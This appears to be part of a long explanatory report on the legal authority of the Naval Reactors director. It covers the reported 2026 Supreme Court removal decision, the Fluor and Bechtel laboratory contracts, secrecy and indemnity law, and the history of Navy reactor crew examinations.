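Until June 2026, the main precedent for protecting officials from dismissal by a President was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a law that let Presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

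In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the commission, without alleging any of these failings. She sued, and lower courts ruled for her because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same commission and the same statute. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and upheld her dismissal.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, who cannot exercise it alone. Officials who use that power act on the President's behalf, and voters can hold the President responsible for their actions only if the President can fire them. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in court. Roberts treated all three as executive work, so Congress could not shield the people who do it from removal.

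The opinion also addressed whether a fixed term protects an official from removal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, cited research suggesting that people in the country's early years understood a fixed term to prevent removal before it ended. She pointed to an 1820 law that gave many officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, and Congress would hardly have needed that "but" if terms gave no protection. Roberts replied with James Madison's 1789 proposal that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve a term of years unless the President removed him sooner. On this view, Congress may set a term, and the official needs a new appointment when it expires, but the President can still remove the official earlier.

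The majority declined to decide the position of judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also set apart the Federal Reserve because of its history, and in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal. Naval Reactors cannot easily claim either exception, because its director is not a judge and the program grew up inside the executive branch.

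The majority did not address the question that matters most for the director. It made no ruling on inferior officers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out, so *Perkins* remains a precedent. But the research service thinks the decision may have called into question the old principles that the power to remove an official belongs to whoever appoints that official and that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers.

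Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, described the holding as one about "principal officers", but Sotomayor saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to them, since inferior officers also use some executive power and Roberts had quoted Madison on a chain of dependence reaching down to "the lowest officers". She noted that the government's lawyer had not denied that the logic extended to inferior officers.

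### What follows for an eight-year term like the director's

The rest is inference, because no court has applied *Slaughter* to the director or to a rule that requires two Secretaries to agree.

The eight-year term itself is probably constitutional. Roberts accepted limited terms so long as the President can remove the official before the term ends, and the 1982 order does not clearly deny the President that power. A court could therefore uphold section 3 by reading it to bind only the two Secretaries. The President could then dismiss the director directly or order both Secretaries to do it, and the court would not have to decide a constitutional question.

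If a court read section 3 as binding the President too, the director would have to rely on *Perkins*, which would be difficult even without *Slaughter*. By 2020 the Supreme Court was describing the exception for inferior officers as covering those with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The director has a great deal of both kinds of authority, including the power under section 5 of the order to prescribe and enforce safety standards and directly supervise two laboratories. The director therefore looks more like the agency heads whom the Court now wants Presidents to control than like the cadet engineer in *Perkins*.

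The director's case would be even harder to win because every director so far has been a serving officer, and judges are reluctant to tell the commander in chief which admiral must hold which post. A civilian director would at least avoid that objection.

If the Energy Secretary tried to dismiss the director over the Navy Secretary's objection, the double-consent rule would probably still apply. *Slaughter* protects the President's control over subordinates, and requiring one subordinate to get another's consent does not reduce that control as long as the President can overrule them both.

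Even a director with a good legal case against removal might not be reinstated. Parsons and Perkins sued for pay, as did the estate of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, which the estate won after his death. In *Slaughter* the government argued that courts have no power to reinstate a dismissed official. Sotomayor rejected that argument, and the majority did not need to decide the question because it upheld the dismissal.

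If the Court struck down a limit on removing the director, the rest of the order would probably stand. The majority in *Slaughter* noted that in earlier cases the Court had struck only the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute intact. The President would still need a replacement with experience in naval nuclear propulsion whom both Secretaries were willing to appoint. If the replacement were an officer, the President would also have to nominate that person for admiral, and a single senator could again delay the vote for months.

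## Authority over the laboratories and the companies that run them

Every director has the same powers in the Department of Energy. Section 5 of the 1982 order requires the Secretary of Energy to assign the director all the functions of the former Division of Naval Reactors, plus any other naval propulsion work the department does. Section 6 covers reporting and access.

### What the Secretary of Energy must assign

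In the text that the Reagan Library publishes, Section 5 begins with "direct supervision" over the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, the spent-fuel facility in Idaho, and the prototype plants. The prototype plants are working reactors on land, used to test equipment and train operators.

The Department of Energy wording is broader than the Navy wording, under which the director supervises "all technical aspects" of propulsion work. In the Department of Energy, the director supervises whole laboratories, including their staffing, spending and security as well as their engineering. According to the department's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, a page listing the contract documents, the Bettis laboratory leads the design of the reactor plant for the Ford-class aircraft carriers, and the Knolls laboratory leads for the Virginia-class attack submarines and the Columbia class.

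The order then lists sixteen activities for the Department of Energy, from research, design and acquisition through testing, overhaul and refuelling to "ultimate disposition". The Navy list is identical except that it has "procurement" instead of "acquisition". A pump therefore stays under the director's authority from the laboratory drawing to the ship to the waste site. A Secretary of Energy could not transfer the last stage to the department's cleanup office unless Congress changed the law, because the order assigns that function to the director.

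Section 5 also makes the director responsible for reactor safety and radiation control, for training, and for administering the program. Administration includes overseeing security, the transport of nuclear material, public information, procurement and fiscal management. Most of the director's practical control over contractors comes through procurement and fiscal management.

### "Personnel" and "Government personnel"

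The order gives the director "assistance and concurrence" in selecting, training, qualifying and assigning anyone who reports to the director and anyone who supervises, operates or maintains a naval reactor plant. Concurrence means that an appointment needs the director's agreement.

For the second group, the Energy half of the order refers to "personnel" and the Navy half refers to "Government personnel". The provisions on direct access, section 6 for Energy and section 9 for the Navy, differ in the same way.

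The distinction appears twice, so it is unlikely to be a mistake. Courts usually presume that drafters who use a word in one provision and omit it from a parallel one do so on purpose. On that reading, the director's say over personnel in the Department of Energy extends to the staff of private contractors. Otherwise the provision would cover few people, because a contractor operates and maintains the department's prototype plants. In the Navy, sailors and workers at the Navy's own shipyards are government personnel, but employees of a private shipbuilder are not.

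The director's right of concurrence may not cover a physicist at Bettis who models reactor cores, because that job does not involve supervising, operating or maintaining a plant. For such staff, the director would have to rely on the general power to supervise the laboratory. The right of concurrence also requires other officials to obtain the director's agreement before they act, but the order does not require companies to do so.

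### How the 1999 act keeps other Energy officials out

Former Senator Warren Rudman, whose advisory panel had proposed what became the NNSA, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 1999 that Naval Reactors should join the new agency but keep its "current structure and legal authority". Bowman (2000), then the director of Naval Reactors, quoted this with approval in *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman*, a few days before the NNSA began work. Congress had already followed the advice in two provisions.

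The first is the exception that keeps the director's functions outside the Administrator's authority. It appears in section 2402 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrator for Nuclear Security*, which also lists twenty examples of what the Administrator controls, including budgets, personnel, security and contract administration. The Administrator can therefore use the section to manage the contract for a weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos, but not to take over the management of Bettis and Knolls.

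The exception appears only in subsection (b), while subsection (c) makes the Administrator the senior procurement executive, responsible for the whole agency's purchasing system. An Administrator could cite subsection (c) to impose a general purchasing policy on Naval Reactors. The director could reply that the order assigns oversight of the program's procurement to the director and overrides conflicting parts of the 1999 act. Ordinary purchasing policy most likely applies until it interferes with the director's work, but the text does not specify what counts as interference.

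The second provision, section 2410, as printed in U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, exempts employees of NNSA contractors from the "authority, direction, or control" of any Department of Energy official outside the NNSA, except the Secretary. A parallel rule covers the NNSA's own staff.

If the department's environmental office objects to how Bettis stores its chemicals, its officials may write to Naval Reactors or complain to the Secretary, but they may not instruct the laboratory's staff to move them. Without this rule, a laboratory manager could receive conflicting instructions from Naval Reactors and another office in the department, and would have to guess which to obey.

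Under an exception in section 2410, the Secretary or the Secretary's delegate has direct control over NNSA and contractor staff for intelligence and counterintelligence work. The section also bars anyone from holding one post inside the NNSA and another in the rest of the Department of Energy, but exempts the director. This rule concerns only Energy posts, so the director's Navy post would not have broken it. The exemption removes any doubt about whether being director under the 1982 order counts as a second Energy post.

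One part of section 2410, however, makes every NNSA officer and employee subject to the Administrator's authority, without an exception for Naval Reactors. Read alone, it would put the director's staff under the Administrator, but section 2402 and the clause that lets the order prevail probably leave the Administrator some authority over them as agency employees and none over their propulsion work.

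The 1999 act also stops the Secretary from reorganising the NNSA as freely as the rest of the department. Under section 2409, the Secretary may not abolish or merge any of the NNSA's units, or transfer any of its functions, with a few narrow exceptions.

### Why the order does not bind a company

All these rules govern officials. The 1982 order mentions no company or contract, and it sets no penalty for a private party that ignores the director. When Congress froze the order's text in 1984, it did not extend the order to anyone else.

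Fluor Marine Propulsion, which runs the laboratories, would probably breach its contract if it disregarded a letter from headquarters, but it would not violate the 1982 order. The director's power over the company depends on things outside the order, including that contract, government ownership of the laboratories, control of the money, the law on nuclear secrets, and protection from accident claims.

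The Department of Energy has its own rules for management and operating contracts, in part 970 of title 48 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The department writes standard clauses from these rules into each contract, covering changes, fees, records, property and many other subjects. A company becomes subject to most of the rules by signing the contract.

### The current contracts

Naval Reactors chose Fluor Marine Propulsion in July 2018 after an open competition, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion*, a report based on the program's announcement. Fluor Corporation set up the subsidiary for this work, and it replaced a similar Bechtel subsidiary whose contracts expired that September.

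Fluor has two contracts, one with each department. The Energy contract, published as the Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, was worth just over $17 billion at signing: $8.5 billion for five years from October 2018, $8.5 billion for an optional five more, and $250,000 for the handover from Bechtel. The government exercised the option, and Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* reports that the contract now runs through 2028. It ends on September 30 of that year.

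Both contracts have grown, and their ceilings total $37.7 billion, compared with the roughly $30 billion that Naval Reactors estimated in 2018. Govly's *Definitive Contract #89233018CNR000004*, an entry in a procurement database, lists a ceiling of $18.5 billion for the Energy contract, of which the department has awarded $14.8 billion. The Navy contract is worth up to $19.2 billion, according to HigherGov. ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work* (2026) reported that the Defense Department announced another $1.03 billion of work for the company in June 2026.

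### What the government owns

Because the government owns the laboratories, Fluor would lose any right to occupy them if its contract ended, and another company could take them over. Under the Department of Energy's acquisition rules, equipment that a contractor buys at government expense becomes government property as soon as the vendor transfers it. Most records the contractor creates also belong to the government, with exceptions such as personnel files and the company's private financial papers.

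Under the Department of Energy's previous contract with Bechtel, *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2008), Bechtel could ask to keep classified documents when the work ended, but it could not keep special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium.

Employees also tend to stay in their jobs when the operating company changes. Before 2008, Bechtel Bettis ran the Bettis laboratory, and KAPL, Inc., a Lockheed Martin company, ran Knolls. When the government combined the work under one company, it required that company to offer existing staff the same pay and benefits and to take over their pension plans.

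The government can replace a contractor without rebuilding the laboratory, which makes its threat to do so more believable. The threat is weaker when few other companies are willing to take the job. HigherGov's entry records only two bids for the 2018 Navy contract. If only one company had bid, Naval Reactors would have had little choice.

### What the contract lets Naval Reactors direct

The government uses contracts such as Bechtel's to turn the director's authority over officials into a company's duty. Bechtel's statement of work required it to run the sites in line with any "directions and instructions" that the department thought necessary, if they were consistent with the contract. Where it had no instructions, the company was to use its best judgment, skill and care.

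Another clause, headed "General Direction and Control", required the company to acknowledge that Naval Reactors provides technical and administrative direction and approval for all the company's work. The company also had to give Naval Reactors access to its staff, its internal audits and its critiques, which are reviews held after something goes wrong. It had to promptly report lawsuits, press inquiries and problems in its technical work.

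The controls went well beyond engineering.

| Subject | What the contract required of Bechtel |
|---|---|
| Work program | Submit a detailed seven-year plan for approval and update it every year |
| Staff numbers | Stay within the personnel ceilings in Naval Reactors' financial plans |
| Senior managers | Fill key posts from inside the program; go outside only in exceptional cases and with prior approval |
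| Pay | Obtain approval for individual pay decisions for anyone earning more than $115,000 a year |
| Consultants | Hire them only in exceptional cases and with written approval |
| Publications | Submit material at least eight weeks before release; this duty lasted twenty years from the issue of the contract |

Fluor's contract has clauses on the same subjects, several under the same titles, including "General Direction and Control" and "Budget Approvals and Manpower".

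The rule on senior managers limits the company's choice of managers, much as the concurrence provision limits the choice of officials. A standard key-personnel clause in the Energy Department's rules also requires the company to notify the government, justify the change and obtain written approval before replacing a named manager. The company may remove a manager immediately for misconduct or incompetence if it gives notice when or before it does so. The company still does the hiring, and the Bechtel contract provided that Bechtel's employees "shall not be deemed employees of the Government".

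Under both the Bechtel and Fluor contracts, only the named contracting officers, who have written authority to sign for the government, may change a term, waive a requirement or accept work that falls short of one. These officers work at the Naval Reactors Laboratory Field Office, so the director does not have to go to a separate purchasing department. But an engineer at headquarters, however senior, cannot add a term to either contract by letter.

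The government also needs Bechtel's agreement to add some new terms to the contract. In October 2015, the Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2015) added two clauses, on sponsoring conferences and reporting subcontracts, by "Mutual Agreement of the Parties". The form required Bechtel's signature, though the company had little reason to refuse such minor additions.

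Departmental directives are easier to impose. These are the Department of Energy's general instructions on subjects such as emergency planning and computer security, and each laboratory contract lists the ones that apply. The standard clause, 48 CFR 970.5204-2, lets the contracting officer revise the list without the company's agreement, after giving the company a chance to describe the effect on cost and schedule. The first modification of Fluor's contract, the Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2018), removed a manual on telecommunications security and added an order on technical security, among other updates. Other parts of the department can influence the laboratories by writing directives, but the contracting officer decides which ones go into the contract.

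### Budget, fee and termination

The government covers the laboratories' allowable costs and pays the company a fee. The money comes in instalments. In September 2018, days before Fluor took over, the department committed about $262 million, or about 3 percent of the $8.5 billion total for a five-year period. Fluor could not spend any of it until October 1 or until the contracting officer approved its readiness, whichever came later.

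A company that works this way has little of its own money at stake and cannot fund a project that Naval Reactors has refused. Under the Bechtel contract, if the company knowingly skipped a required approval, the government did not have to pay the expense. If the contracting officer disallowed a cost that the government had already paid, the company had fifteen days to return the money. After that, the government could deduct it from the company's fee.

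For the contract year that began in October 2015, Bechtel was due a fee of $7.8 million, or 0.8 percent of the estimated costs of $978 million. The fee was below 1 percent in every year on record except the first. It was also fixed, so the company earned nothing extra by spending more.

Competition pushed the fee lower still. Department of Energy rules set a maximum fee based on the size and type of work, and bidders offer to accept a percentage of it. Bechtel's percentage was 82.5 and Fluor's is 50. Applied to the same base as Bechtel's fee for that year, Fluor's percentage would produce about $4.8 million. That amount excludes the separate fixed fee that the Navy pays Fluor.

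Because the fee is fixed, Naval Reactors cannot raise or lower it each year to reward or punish a company, but it has other ways to respond to poor work. The Bechtel contract tied the government's assessment of performance to the company's future work and budget, and to whether it would receive the second five years. The government could also reduce the fee after certain failures to protect classified information or the environment. Fluor already has its second five years, so the next decision is who will run the laboratories after September 2028.

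As a last resort, the government can terminate the contract. The standard clause for this type of contract allows termination for default, after a notice that gives the company time to correct the fault. It also allows termination for convenience, when the government no longer wants the contract, without proof of fault. In either case the company would receive its allowable costs but lose the rest of its fee. Fluor Corporation has also guaranteed its subsidiary's performance, so it cannot simply let a company with few assets fail.

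Ending the contract in the middle of a submarine design would be disruptive. The 2018 handover took almost three months, even with a planned end date. Threatening to end the contract is therefore a poor way to settle a minor disagreement, which is one reason the contract has so many smaller controls.

### A design change from headquarters to the laboratory

Suppose technicians find small cracks in a valve at the prototype site in New York, and engineers at headquarters conclude that the same valve on a new class of submarine needs a different alloy.

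The decision falls within section 5 of the order, which gives the director responsibility for the design and specification of propulsion plants. Laboratory engineers would do the analysis and might propose the alloy themselves, but headquarters has to approve the revised specification. Bowman described a real example from February 2000, when headquarters approved the first system description for a new carrier's reactor plant, covering its steam generating system. The design work at that stage was in preparation for buying large forgings, which take years to make.

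Headquarters sends its decision to the laboratory. If the approved work plan and budget already cover valve design, the company that runs it must make the change under the "directions and instructions" clause. The company assigns engineers, reruns the safety calculations, revises the drawings and helps the government's equipment suppliers work to the new specification. Field office staff watch the work and can ask to see the calculations.

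Suppose instead that the new alloy needs an unplanned two-year test program. A contracting officer can issue a written direction under the standard Changes clause, 48 CFR 970.5243-1, which covers additional work within the general scope of the contract. The officer also has to find the money, perhaps by postponing other planned work.

If the company thinks headquarters has chosen the wrong alloy, it can object. Bechtel, in its statement of values, called dissenting opinions a necessary part of the laboratories' culture. If headquarters holds to its decision, the company must still do the work. It can claim a higher fee, normally within thirty days, if the direction materially changes the amount or character of the work. If the two sides cannot agree, the claim goes through the contract's disputes procedure and can reach a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The Changes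 clause does not let the company stop work in the meantime.

If the company refused outright, the government could withhold approval for its other spending, record the failure in its performance assessment and begin terminating the contract for default. The director could not fine the company under the 1982 order or ask a prosecutor to charge it with disobeying a specification.

Fluor could lawfully refuse a direction outside the scope of its contract. If headquarters told it to build a commercial power station in another country, Fluor could reply that it had agreed only to run naval laboratories. The government would then have to negotiate a new agreement or find another company.

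For a ship already in service, the change would also need action in the Navy. The same director would supervise that work under section 7 of the order.

### Restricted Data

The law on nuclear secrets, unlike the contract, binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. The Atomic Energy Act created the category of Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's contract with Bechtel defines it as data on nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. Most information on civilian power reactors is now public, but much of the design of naval reactors is not.

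Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. If a Fluor engineer designs a better reactor core at home, the design may be Restricted Data before any official has seen it. The company cannot publish the work or sell it to a foreign shipbuilder. The duty not to disclose it continues after the engineer resigns and after the contract ends. Disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States can carry a sentence of life imprisonment.

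These rules also give the government some control over individuals. Nobody at the laboratories may see Restricted Data without a security clearance, and the government decides who gets one. An engineer who loses a clearance cannot continue classified design work, even if the company wants to keep the engineer. The government can use this power only for security reasons and through a set procedure, so the power does not replace the contract's rules on managers.

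Bechtel's contract required it to report any change in foreign ownership, control or influence, and to follow written instructions to protect classified information if the government saw a risk. The contracting officer could terminate the contract if Bechtel failed to comply. The contract also protected unclassified information about naval propulsion, under a Navy instruction and export control law.

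Secrecy law mainly allows the government to prohibit actions, such as hiring an uncleared engineer or publishing a paper. The government cannot use it to make a company redesign a valve.

### Indemnity for nuclear accidents

A serious reactor accident could bankrupt any company that ran a laboratory. This risk was discouraging private companies from nuclear work, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Department of Energy must now agree to indemnify its contractors, which means that it pays the public's claims for injury and damage on their behalf, even when the contractor was negligent. The present limit, initially $10 billion for each accident, rises with inflation.

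The standard indemnity clause also gives the government a role in any lawsuit. The company must report claims promptly. Once it appears that the government will have to pay, the company needs approval to settle, and the Attorney General can take over the defence.

Indemnity makes a company more willing to accept the director's orders, though it gives the director no power to issue them. Fluor can leave the final decision to the director because the government will cover most of the public's losses if that decision proves wrong. Without that protection, Fluor would be risking its survival on technical decisions made in Washington, and would have good reason to insist on a veto over anything it thought unsafe.

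The protection covers nuclear accidents only. It does not extend to the ordinary lawsuits that any employer may face.

### Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory

One such lawsuit reached the Supreme Court in 2008. The demand for naval reactors had changed after the Cold War, and for fiscal year 1996 the government ordered Knolls to reduce its workforce. About a hundred employees accepted an offer to leave, but KAPL, Inc. still had more than thirty jobs to cut.

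The company told its managers to score their staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills. It added points for years of service and used the totals to decide whom to lay off. Of the 31 salaried employees it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. Clifford Meacham and 27 others sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. They argued, among other things, that the scoring had harmed older workers much more than younger ones, whether or not the company intended it. Their statistical expert testified that chance would rarely produce such a result, and a jury found for them on this claim.

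The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer defend a practice that hurts older workers if the practice relied on "reasonable factors other than age". In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the employer must prove that its factors were reasonable. The appeals court had ruled for the company because the workers had not shown that its scoring was unreasonable, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

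The Court treated KAPL, Inc. as it would any private employer. The government had ordered the workforce reduction and owned the laboratory, but the Court mentioned these facts only as background. Naval Reactors could lower the number of jobs, and the personnel ceilings in the later Bechtel contract also allowed it to do so. The company chose how to make the cuts and whom to lay off, and it had to defend those choices in court.

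The Court had made a similar distinction in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), decided seven weeks after Reagan signed the order. Three companies that worked for the Department of Energy in New Mexico, including the operator of the Sandia weapons laboratory, paid their bills from accounts that the government funded. The government argued that the state could not tax the companies because that amounted to taxing the United States. The Court disagreed and held that the companies were separate from the government despite its close control over their work.

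This separation benefits the director because the company handles hiring, layoffs and union negotiations, and is the defendant when an employee sues. But the director has to leave the company enough freedom to obey employment law. If headquarters sent Fluor a list of older engineers to dismiss, the 1982 order would not excuse the company for dismissing them.

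## Authority over the fleet, its crews and the shipyards

In the Navy, the director supervises only nuclear propulsion, on ships and in shipyards that other people run. Sections 7 to 9 of the 1982 order describe the Navy post.

### What the Secretary of the Navy must assign

In the Reagan Library text, Section 7 requires the Secretary of the Navy to make the director responsible for supervising "all technical aspects" of the Navy's nuclear propulsion work. These include "operating practices and procedures", so Naval Reactors controls the procedure a sailor follows to start a reactor as well as the design of the pump that cools it. The list does not cover the ship's movements or missions.

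Naval Reactors both holds technical authority for reactor accidents and verifies compliance, while other offices handle most of the other hazards that could cause the loss of a submarine. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), produced through an exchange in which NASA studied the submarine force's safety methods, includes a chart of submarine hazards. For flooding, one office in Naval Sea Systems Command has technical authority and another verifies compliance.

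The director's responsibility can also be limited to part of a ship's propulsion plant. McKee told the Naval Historical Foundation that Naval Reactors designed the whole plant for the first ship of each class. In later ships it kept responsibility for the primary plant, which contains the reactor, but not for the secondary plant, where steam drives the turbines. The order refers to propulsion plants without making this distinction, so a director could arguably claim responsibility for both in every ship.

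Section 8 makes the director responsible within the Navy for reactor safety and radiation control, including "prescribing and enforcing standards" that protect crews, workers, the public and the environment. Rickover had made such decisions long before the order. In 1957 the chief of the Bureau of Ships, where Rickover held his Navy post, proposed reducing reactor shielding to save weight. According to Duncan's history, which the Department of Energy publishes online, Rickover kept to his rule that nobody in the program should receive more radiation than civilian authorities allowed for civilians.

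Rickover also demanded more than federal rules required. In December 1977 he signed an inspection report highly critical of radiation control at the Navy's Portsmouth shipyard. Two months later he described the yard's strict controls to a House subcommittee, whose chairman asked him to reconcile the two accounts. The yard was obeying federal regulations, but Rickover was certain it could do better.

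Under section 9, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations "in addition to any other organizational assignments" in the Navy. This wording lets Naval Reactors remain part of Naval Sea Systems Command while its head reports to a more senior officer. In 2003 a three-star vice admiral led the command, while Admiral Bowman, who ran Naval Reactors within it, had four stars. The director is also on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, under the code N00N. According to the website NR-HA, the order created this position and Rickover never held it.

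The director also has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy on propulsion matters. If the head of Naval Sea Systems Command wanted to postpone a reactor repair to free a dry dock, the director could object directly to the Chief of Naval Operations and the Secretary without the command's permission. Either of them might still side with the command.

### Choosing and training the operators

Section 7 covers the Navy's nuclear power schools. It also applies the director's right of concurrence to the government personnel who run and maintain the plants. For example, the Navy needs the director's agreement to assign an engineer officer to a submarine.

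Rickover had used his civilian post to establish this practice. He believed that most officers who had commanded diesel submarines in the Second World War could not adapt to nuclear technology. He argued that because he was responsible to the AEC for the safe operation of its reactors, he had to train the operators, and that he had to interview a man to know whether he was worth training. The Navy eventually accepted a compromise in which its personnel bureau nominated officers and Rickover interviewed them. Nobody could command a nuclear ship unless Rickover had accepted him into the program.

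Three senior engineers questioned each candidate before Rickover did, and he occasionally overruled them, both to accept candidates and to reject them. McKee continued the interviews and described his own as just as tough but less harsh. In 2003 NASA found that at least two engineers interviewed every officer who applied to operate reactors, and that the director then interviewed each officer and made the final decision. U.S. Navy (2025) rules require undergraduates who apply to become nuclear instructors to agree to enlist if the director accepts them.

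New officers spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School in South Carolina and another 24 learning to run a working reactor, according to the Department of Energy's *The United States Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2020). Some do the second part on ships moored in Charleston and others at the prototype plant in West Milton, New York. The New York plant belongs to the Department of Energy, so students who train there move from a Navy school to one of the department's reactors. They stay under the same director because section 7 covers the school and section 5 covers the prototype. In Rickover's time roughly one officer in ten failed the course, and he studied each record himself before dropping anyone.

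Later in their careers, all these officers must pass an engineer's examination administered by Naval Reactors headquarters. Anyone about to command a nuclear-powered ship must also complete a course there on running the propulsion plant. The director can therefore keep an officer from becoming eligible for command, but does not choose captains.

The power over assignments has to fit within the Navy's other personnel rules. The 1986 Goldwater-Nichols Act, which reorganised the armed forces, generally required officers to serve in a joint post with the other services before they could become admirals. McKee obtained an exemption for nuclear-trained officers, which his successor kept, but it had ended by 2000. McKee complained that the Navy then had to shorten tours on nuclear ships to make room for joint posts.

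### The captain remains responsible

Sections 7 to 9 do not authorize the director to command a ship. A submarine's captain takes orders from a squadron commander and the fleet, and remains responsible for the safety of the whole ship, including its reactor.

McKee used to tell midshipmen who thought future captains did not need to study engineering that, after serious battle damage, the captain would have to decide whether to keep fighting, withdraw or abandon ship. A captain who did not understand the plant, he said, would be leaving the crew's lives to the engineer officer, who might be a new lieutenant.

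In October 2026 the Navy removed the captain, second in command and senior enlisted sailor of the submarine USS South Dakota (Slayton, 2026, *Entire command team of USS South Dakota relieved following grounding incident*). The captain had held the post for less than four months. Two members of Congress said the removals were because the submarine had run aground. Running aground is a failure of navigation, and the 1982 order does not make the director responsible for navigation.

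Captains of nuclear-powered warships write to the director about their ships' reactors. In 2003 they did so every three months, or every month while the ship was undergoing maintenance. They also had to send the director a report on any problem serious enough to count as an "incident", and engineers at headquarters reviewed the steps the ship proposed to prevent a repeat.

### How the crew examinations began

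In the program's early years, Rickover's staff tested the crews, chiefly under Theodore Rockwell, one of his senior engineers. They questioned a new ship's crew when construction was nearly complete and again after each refuelling. Rickover would not let anyone start the reactor until he was satisfied with the answers, but he had no such check on a crew already at sea. Rockwell wanted to examine every operating crew every two years. By the time he resigned in August 1964, the fleet was clearly becoming too large for headquarters to keep to that schedule.

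The only other people who knew enough to judge a crew were the fleet's nuclear-trained officers. Rickover was reluctant to trust anyone outside his organisation on safety, and he had no naval authority to make the fleet judge its crews. He was an engineering duty officer, a specialist who designs and maintains ships, and such officers could not give orders to the officers who operated the ships.

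William Wegner, Rickover's deputy, found a way around this by using Rickover's post at the Atomic Energy Commission. As a commission official, Rickover had a duty to make sure that the people running its reactors were safe operators. Wegner used that authority as the basis for a plan to have boards of fleet officers examine the crews. Rickover would choose every board member and receive a copy of each report.

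The Navy needed three boards in the Atlantic and two in the Pacific to inspect every ship at least once a year. The senior member of each submarine board was a captain who had commanded a submarine, and the other three members were lieutenant commanders who had served as engineer officers. Crews normally knew the inspection date about six months ahead, but those on a ship with a poor record might get only 48 hours' notice.

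Duncan describes one of these inspections, officially an Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination, on a submarine armed with Polaris missiles. The board came aboard from a tug in the early morning and spent about four hours reviewing training plans, maintenance records and reports. The submarine then ran drills into the night, including a sudden reactor shutdown while submerged. The examiners synchronised their watches and observed from different parts of the plant. They could not touch equipment, answer questions or give orders to anyone on watch. The captain could decline a drill for a good reason or stop one that was going badly.

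Between drills, the senior member crawled through the lower compartments with a flashlight to check their condition. The board then questioned crew members in private, asking enlisted sailors what they would do if an instrument gave an unusual reading. Two young officers had to explain the theory behind the plant and work out answers mathematically.

The board graded the ship on operations, administration, radiation control and chemistry, material condition, cleanliness and stowage, and level of knowledge, and gave an overall mark. It had to finish the report before leaving. For each drill, the members used their notes to reconstruct the order of events, so they would not mark down a sailor who had acted correctly on the information he had. A member who disagreed with the others had to explain his position and either persuade them or be persuaded, because he might have been the only one in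 a position to see a mistake.

After midnight, the captain and the senior member met with the squadron commander, the captain's superior. There they could discuss weak individuals frankly. A larger meeting with the ship's nuclear-trained officers followed.

The formal report reached Rickover a few weeks later. If a ship had slipped in any category, he required the captain to write him a letter explaining the failures and specifying corrections, and he did not accept a promise to try harder. If a ship was below average in several categories, he telephoned the captain and attacked his ability, intelligence and character. Duncan does not describe Rickover dismissing a captain over a poor result, and as an engineering duty officer, he would have had no power to do so. But the squadron commander, who did have authority over the captain, had already heard the findings.

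### Examinations under the 1982 order

The 1982 order made Wegner's argument unnecessary. Under section 8, a director can rely on the Navy post for authority that Rickover had to draw from the commission. As submarine officers, his successors have also had far more standing among captains than a specialist in ship design. McKee, who had commanded a submarine, thought this experience was one of the main differences between him and Rickover.

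The Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board continued to examine the fleet, and by 2003 it was also checking how well each ship examined itself. Ships had to hold a critique and identify what to correct, even after events too minor to report to headquarters. The board reviewed these critiques during its examinations, and Naval Reactors did so during its own audits. A crew that had recorded and fixed many small faults would do better in these reviews than one that had recorded suspiciously few.

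According to the Department of Energy, crew members must requalify whenever they join a new ship, regardless of experience. They then continue with lectures and accident drills aboard ship. This lets the captain find a weak operator before an outside board does.

### How each post strengthens the other

Money from the Department of Energy helped McKee start work on the Seawolf, an attack submarine of the 1980s. Naval Reactors had not designed a new propulsion plant for an attack submarine since 1964, and McKee worried that the Soviet Union was catching up.

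The Pentagon's process for approving a new submarine was slow, but the design of the propulsion plant relied mainly on resources from the Department of Energy, which approved work faster. McKee obtained the agreement of both Lehman and the Secretary of Energy, and was able to order equipment with long manufacturing times early in the submarine's development. An official with only a Navy post would have had to wait for the Pentagon or persuade the Department of Energy to begin work on a ship that the Navy had not yet approved.

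McKee acknowledged that this head start upset some officials in the Pentagon and the Navy Secretary's office. They had some reason to object, because a submarine becomes harder to cancel or shrink once its propulsion plant is well advanced, so the faster department can weaken the slower one's review. McKee regarded the speed as an advantage, but he gave no dates or sums that would show how much time he saved.

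Department of Energy money also supported the Navy's side of the program. McKee said it paid for most of his research and development, a significant part of selection and training, and a substantial part of the cost of his staff and of his technical representatives in the shipyards. A cut in the Navy's budget would therefore not necessarily have removed those representatives from the yards.

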